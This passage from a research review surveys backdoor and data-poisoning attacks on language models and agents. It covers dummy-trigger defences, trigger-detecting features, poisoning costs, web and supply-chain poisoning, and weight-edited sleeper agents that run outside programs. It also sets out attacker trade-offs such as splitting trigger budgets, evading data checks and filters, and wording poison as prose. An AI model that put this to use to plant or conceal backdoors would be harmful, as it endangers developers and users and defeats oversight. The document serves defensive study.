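Kim and Lee's defender does not have to guess the attacker's behaviour. During instruction tuning, the defender adds four short nonsense triggers to the training data, each paired with its own string of unrelated words and each taking up 1% of the data. The defender hopes the model will learn one general rule for all strange inputs, including the attacker's trigger, which the defender can then break.

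To break it, they train the model further on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. They give each example both with and without the defensive triggers. If $x_d$ is a prompt with a defensive trigger, $y$ the proper answer and $y_d$ the nonsense, the training rewards a high value of

$$R = \log \sigma\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. At the same time, the model keeps learning to give the proper answer to the clean prompt.

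The method worked on all four attack triggers that had been tested with the word filter. On Llama 2 and Qwen3 8B, the success rate of rude-answer backdoors fell from 49–96% to below 1%, and that of refusal backdoors fell from 36–89% to below 4%. The method contributed little to some of the results for the GPT-4o rewriting trigger, because training on the 128 clean examples alone had already reduced that trigger's success rate from 84% to 2% in the rude Llama model.

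Normal performance suffered more on Qwen than on Llama. Poisoned Qwen models that answered rudely followed 78% to 85% of ordinary instructions correctly before the defence and 77% to 81% after it, compared with 90% for a Qwen model trained on clean data. For Llama, the figures were 42% to 57% before, 51% to 55% after, and 58% with clean data.

Some evidence suggests that the triggers merged. After the poisoning stage, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's nonsense, and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour. Kim and Lee also looked at the two main directions in which one side's triggers changed Llama's internal activity. On average, these directions accounted for 25% of the other side's change when the behaviour was rudeness and 37% when it was refusal, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. So the changes overlapped but were still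 mostly separate.

The number of defensive triggers turned out to matter a great deal. The table shows the attack's success, in per cent, after the full defence on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters that had learned to answer rudely:

| Defensive triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Ordinary sentence | GPT-4o rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
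| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

With six triggers, the defence failed completely. Kim and Lee suggest that the model learned from so many triggers to respond to anything odd, which strengthened the attacker's trigger too. A defender would find this failure hard to notice, because defenders can test their own triggers but not one they don't know about. Four triggers may not be a safe number for another model.

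Kim and Lee used only one attack trigger per model and list attacks with several triggers as an open problem. If merging works as intended, extra attack triggers would join the shared rule. But if too many triggers make that rule hard to break, an attacker's extra triggers might have the same effect as the defender's fifth and sixth.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Removing one backdoor affects some others but not all, possibly because some triggers share features inside the model. In the models that switch to French or German, Antoun and colleagues found that some features detect a trigger and others pass its effect on. Two triggers could therefore have separate detectors but depend on the same later features. Training the model to ignore one trigger would then disable the other if the training changed the shared features, but not if it changed only the first trigger's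 detector.

They tested this difference in a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. Features in the layer's attention and MLP parts identified triggered prompts perfectly, but switching them off hardly affected the backdoor. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, also identified triggered prompts very well. Switching off a selected group of these reduced French output from 82% of triggered prompts to 3%, and switching off a similar group for German reduced German output from 92% to zero.

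In later layers, the features mostly reflected a choice the model had already made. Switching off the last-layer features most associated with the French trigger didn't reduce the rate of French output, which went from 71% to 77%. A feature can therefore be a reliable sign of a trigger but useless for removing the backdoor.

In the larger model, the French and German triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could compare them, but they shared none in the smaller one. A monitor built from one known trigger might therefore detect others in a large model but miss them in a small one.

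However, this study had only one trigger for each language, so it does not show whether several triggers for the same behaviour share the features that control it. In their neuron-pruning study, Li and colleagues found that triggers make the model's internal activity for a harmful request much more like its activity for a harmless one. Different triggers could all depend on this change. That would fit the dummy method's success when the behaviours matched and its failure when they didn't, since an insult backdoor does not need to make a harmful request look harmless.

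Shared features also create a problem for the defender if the model needs them for ordinary work. Antoun and colleagues note that disrupting the whole route by which a trigger takes effect can stop the backdoor but may also damage the model's normal abilities. They tried to avoid this by using smaller groups of features, though they measured the effect on the backdoor more thoroughly than the effect on other behaviour.

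They also tried to imitate a defender who doesn't know the trigger, by training their sparse autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some of the resulting features could make ordinary English prompts continue in French 91% of the time or in German 93% of the time. But inserting those autoencoders into the model stopped most of the triggered behaviour, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the features were part of the backdoor. In a later layer, where the backdoor survived the insertion, switching off selected features reduced French output from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. However, they had chosen those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who didn't know the trigger could not do.

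## What many triggers add to the strength of poisoning attacks

Most poisoning studies test one trigger at a time. The argument that this understates the danger goes as follows:

1. Attackers can install a very large number of different triggers.
2. Attackers can find triggers that work.
3. Defences depend on finding the triggers.
4. Poisoning is therefore a stronger threat than single-trigger tests suggest.

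The first three statements are each at least partly true. But the conclusion also depends on how many more resources an attacker needs to add extra triggers, which none of them covers.

### A wide choice of triggers

There is good evidence that attackers have a wide choice of triggers among short, uncommon words. Zhang and colleagues replaced their trigger word with two others and got similar results. The best objection is that a wide choice already protects an attacker who plants only one trigger, because it makes that trigger hard to guess, and planting more makes guessing slightly easier. If a tester tries a million of a billion plausible triggers, the chance of hitting a single planted trigger is 0.1%, and the chance of hitting at least one of ten is about 1%.

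Developers' data cleaning also narrows the choice of triggers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to poison when a developer has a language model rewrite web text before training on it. The rewriting removed the poison from less natural texts, such as those meant to cause gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims planted in ordinary prose survived. An odd string is easy for a model to learn, but rewriting may remove it before training. This limit applies mainly to attackers who publish poison on the web, and even they have plenty of ordinary-looking triggers left to try.

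### Choosing a trigger without testing it

Attackers can find working triggers in the laboratory, and a trained generator can write dozens of working paraphrases of one request. But someone who poisons a real model usually has to choose the trigger before training, for a model they have never seen, and gets only one attempt. The trigger they choose may not work reliably. In *PoisonBench*, only three of the eight triggers worked more than 80% of the time on both models.

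An attacker can plant several triggers in case some fail. If each has a three-in-eight chance of working, independently of the others, planting three gives a 76% chance that at least one works ($1 - (5/8)^3$). An attacker who uses only rare words has less need for extra triggers, because those words seldom fail.

The attacker may also not need to find any variants. One of the triggers that Hu and colleagues planted was a whole family of file paths, all containing a particular company's name. After instruction tuning, their largest model issued the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts with paths it had never seen and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poison, so one learned rule covered any number of strings. Unlike someone using "SUDO", an attacker targeting another person's agent can't type the trigger, so it has to appear in the agent's work. These paths would appear on the company's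 computers without the attacker's help.

### Defences that ignore the trigger

The claim that defences depend on finding triggers is the weakest part of the argument. Latent adversarial training and dummy backdoors both act on mechanisms that triggers share, and neither requires the defender to know the attacker's trigger. A defender can also watch what the model does. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent must eventually issue the harmful command, whatever set it off. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions or require a person to approve risky commands, and having more triggers doesn't help an attacker get past these measures.

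Defenders can also trace a model's harmful output back to the poisoned training data. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from a report that a model has written insecure code. It summarises what makes the code unsafe, searches the training data for code with the same logic, and has a language model judge each candidate. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed under 3% of the poisoned examples, and removing the files it found cut the attack's success to nearly zero. Because CodeTracer searches for the unsafe code, one report could lead to the poisoned examples for ten triggers that all produce the same flaw.

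These defences work only if somebody can recognise the bad behaviour. A slightly slanted product recommendation is harder to recognise than a command that downloads and runs a stranger's program, and CodeTracer can't start until someone has noticed a problem. The three code flaws it was tested on also appear in a lot of innocent code, so a defender would need to know how many harmless files it flags. Extra triggers therefore help an attacker most when the target behaviour is subtle and the defender relies on filtering inputs.

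### The price of one trigger

In 2025, Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents a simple backdoor needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 of these documents, but not with 100.

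The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed.

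The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team trained existing chat models further. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German on at least 80% of triggered questions after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. With 1,000 examples, though, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90, depending on a training setting that controls how strongly each example adjusts the model.

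The figure of 250 documents applies to one trigger and one mostly harmless behaviour, in models that had not gone through the later training stages. Souly and colleagues tried a simple version of those stages on models with the German backdoor, teaching them to answer in English even when the question was in German. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%.

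### A more harmful behaviour costs more

Hu and colleagues reported in October 2026 that their agents kept their backdoor through realistic later training. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate after reinforcement learning was 51.9% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so larger models may be more vulnerable.

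As before, these figures are for an attacker who gets 32 attempts at each prompt. When each attempt is counted separately, the largest model's rate was 50.9% with the file paths and 1.8% with the other trigger, a rare string hidden in text that the agent reads. The per-attempt rate is the better guide to what happens when a user makes a request once.

Repeated attempts also help less than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. With the rare string, a constant 1.8% chance per attempt would mean that 32 attempts succeed on about 44% of prompts ($1 - 0.982^{32}$), but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes were evidently concentrated on a few prompts, and on most of the others the attacker could have kept trying without result.

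Some of the difference between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, could come from the tasks used to test them. The researchers tested the file paths in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. They tested the rare string on other tasks and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. They also report no test of set-up requests with paths that lack the company's name, so the poisoned model might issue the command on many set-up requests, whatever the path. Models trained without poison never issued it on the same prompts, so the poison was responsible, but the trigger may be broader than the researchers intended.

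The attack took far more than 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took roughly 500,000, judging by the numbers Hu and colleagues give for lower rates. They tried 250 documents in five training runs, and the finished agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents, the highest success rate of any finished agent was 1.7%, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

Their documents were shorter than Souly and colleagues', about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, so comparing document counts exaggerates the difference. But 2,500 of the short documents had almost no effect, even though they contain about as much text as 250 of the long ones. It takes more poison to make an agent run a command after all its later training than to make an untuned model produce gibberish.

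How the attacker writes the poison also affects how well the attack works. Most of these results come from documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system works. Documents that imitated conversations in which the backdoor activated were much less effective. For the file paths, their success rate was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for ordinary prose. Ordinary prose is also harder for a filter to detect.

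### The price of ten triggers

Ten triggers would take 2,500 poisoned documents if each needed its own 250. The total could plausibly be lower, since Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that similar triggers can reinforce one another. In the extreme case, where the model learns one rule that covers all ten, 250 documents might be enough. No published study appears to have measured the real number, which is the one most needed to judge the argument.

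The result matters because a backdoor seems to need a minimum number of poisoned documents. An attacker who can plant only 250 could make one trigger work. Dividing them equally among three independent triggers would leave 83 for each, fewer than the 100 that failed, so none of the three would work.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to their GPT-3.5 Turbo results, which gives a rough idea of how sharp the threshold is. If $b$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned, the predicted success rate is

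$$s(b) = \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}.$$

Each further poisoned example makes the exponent 10% smaller, which brings the success rate closer to 1. For a dataset of 10,000 examples and an attacker with 100 of them, the formula gives these predictions for independent triggers:

| Triggers | Poisoned examples for each | Predicted success of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | over 99% |
| 2 | 50 | 96% |
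| 4 | 25 | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 5% |

Using two triggers would barely weaken this attack, but using ten would ruin it. The exact figures are unreliable. With its constants rounded as published, the formula reaches 80% at about 35 examples, while the experiments needed 50 to 90, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well. The formula also comes from models with only one trigger, so it can't show how much triggers would reinforce each other.

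An attacker with a limited budget might therefore do better with one broad rule, such as Hu and colleagues' file paths, than with ten separate strings. By implanting one trigger, the attacker gets many usable inputs. But if a defender disables the rule, none of those inputs will work.

### Getting noticed

More poison also gives the developer more to find. Take an attacker who needs 50 poisoned examples for each trigger. Suppose that the developer reads a random 1% of the data, recognises any poison and abandons the dataset if there is any. The attack gets past this check with probability $0.99^{50k}$ if there are $k$ triggers. Suppose also that a later filter catches each trigger 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that the attacker needs only one to get through. The chance that the whole attack works is then

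$$0.99^{50k}\,(1 - 0.9^{k}).$$

If someone checks the data, the attacker's chance of success is 6.1% with one trigger, 7.0% with two, 6.0% with three and 0.4% with ten. If nobody does, the chances are 10%, 19%, 27% and 65%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why extra triggers help a great deal when nobody inspects the data, while even a light check can make using more than two or three counterproductive, unless the triggers share enough of their poison.

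Extra triggers also increase the risk of accidental activation. Even a single trigger can be set off by similar text. Souly and colleagues examined one Llama model that complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger, 7% of those containing a similar but incorrect one, and none of those without a trigger. With ten triggers, a user could by chance type something close to any of the ten. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to keep a backdoor secret for years. It matters less to someone attacking agents, who may want ordinary work to set off the backdoor, though somebody may notice the command each time this happens.

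### Poisoning from the web

The price of an attack depends most of all on the attacker's access. Someone who can only publish text on the web has to get it through the developer's crawling and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a recent crawl. When they put their own text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of it survived the extraction of plain text from the page, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives

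$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of all the pages an attacker might try. At that rate, getting 250 comments into the training data means trying about 190,000 pages. For 2,500 it would be 1.9 million, and for the 500,000 documents in the agent experiment, nearly 400 million. The first figure is within reach of automated commenting, as Graf and colleagues observe, and the last is probably not.

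These estimates are too high in one respect, because most of the pages have no comment section and the attacker could skip them. About 4% of comments on pages with one would get through, so getting 250 through would take roughly 6,300. But the estimates are too low in other respects. The test comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 may not be enough to install a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on real websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some comments. They tested only one developer's published filters.

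They also report evidence on later training that conflicts with Hu and colleagues'. They planted comments that favoured one company over another, without a trigger, and measured how far the models' preferences shifted. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. The agent backdoor, by contrast, became stronger in larger models. The results could both be right, since a general preference and a triggered command are different things to learn, but together they make it risky to assume that every kind of poison works better on larger models.

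Extra triggers may take a lot of resources for an attacker who poisons web data, and the attacker can't be sure that all of them will reach the training data. Using several triggers would give some protection against filtering, but only if they differ in ways that affect whether they are filtered out. If the triggers were ten odd strings, the filters would probably remove them all.

### Poisoning from inside the supply chain

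A data contractor faces fewer obstacles, because it sends examples directly to a developer who has asked for them and will probably use most of them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, discusses such poisoned datasets as one way to make an agent run an attacker's code. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a less direct route. Developers sometimes let an agent work in an environment, such as a set of websites, and train on recordings of what it does. An attacker who controls part of that environment can influence the recordings without direct access to the dataset.

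Judging by Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results, a contractor could install a simple trigger with fewer than 100 examples. Ten triggers might take several hundred, which is a small part of a large contract. But fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections, so a developer can have people read some of the examples. The developer also knows who supplied each one, so after finding one trigger it could check the contractor's other work and find the rest.

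The other route that Minnich and colleagues discuss is a poisoned checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that others download. Its publisher controls all of it and may not need training data. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers backdoored a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that the trigger could be a date, a keyword or an error message. In one test on a model with 8 billion parameters, the agent worked normally for three turns, then encountered an error message and told the computer to download and run an outside program.

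The number of poisoned documents doesn't matter to the publisher. Extra triggers are presumably easy to add too, since Yan and colleagues' EmbedX could link a new word to an existing backdoor in under a second. The argument from many triggers therefore works best for the publisher, but the publisher also has the least need for extra triggers, because one well-chosen trigger is already enough. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

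The best defence against such edits is to compare the model's parameters with those of the original, which does not involve triggers. Reliable detection requires this comparison, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Ordinary further training changes many parameters slightly, while an implanted backdoor changes a few a lot, and more triggers would probably increase the number of suspicious changes. AI agents can also look for odd edits, but a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* objected that Microsoft had given no detection or false-alarm rates for this, and that an attacker could design edits to get past such a scanner. Comparing parameters works only if the original is clean, because a backdoor implanted by poisoned web pages during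 pretraining would be in both copies.
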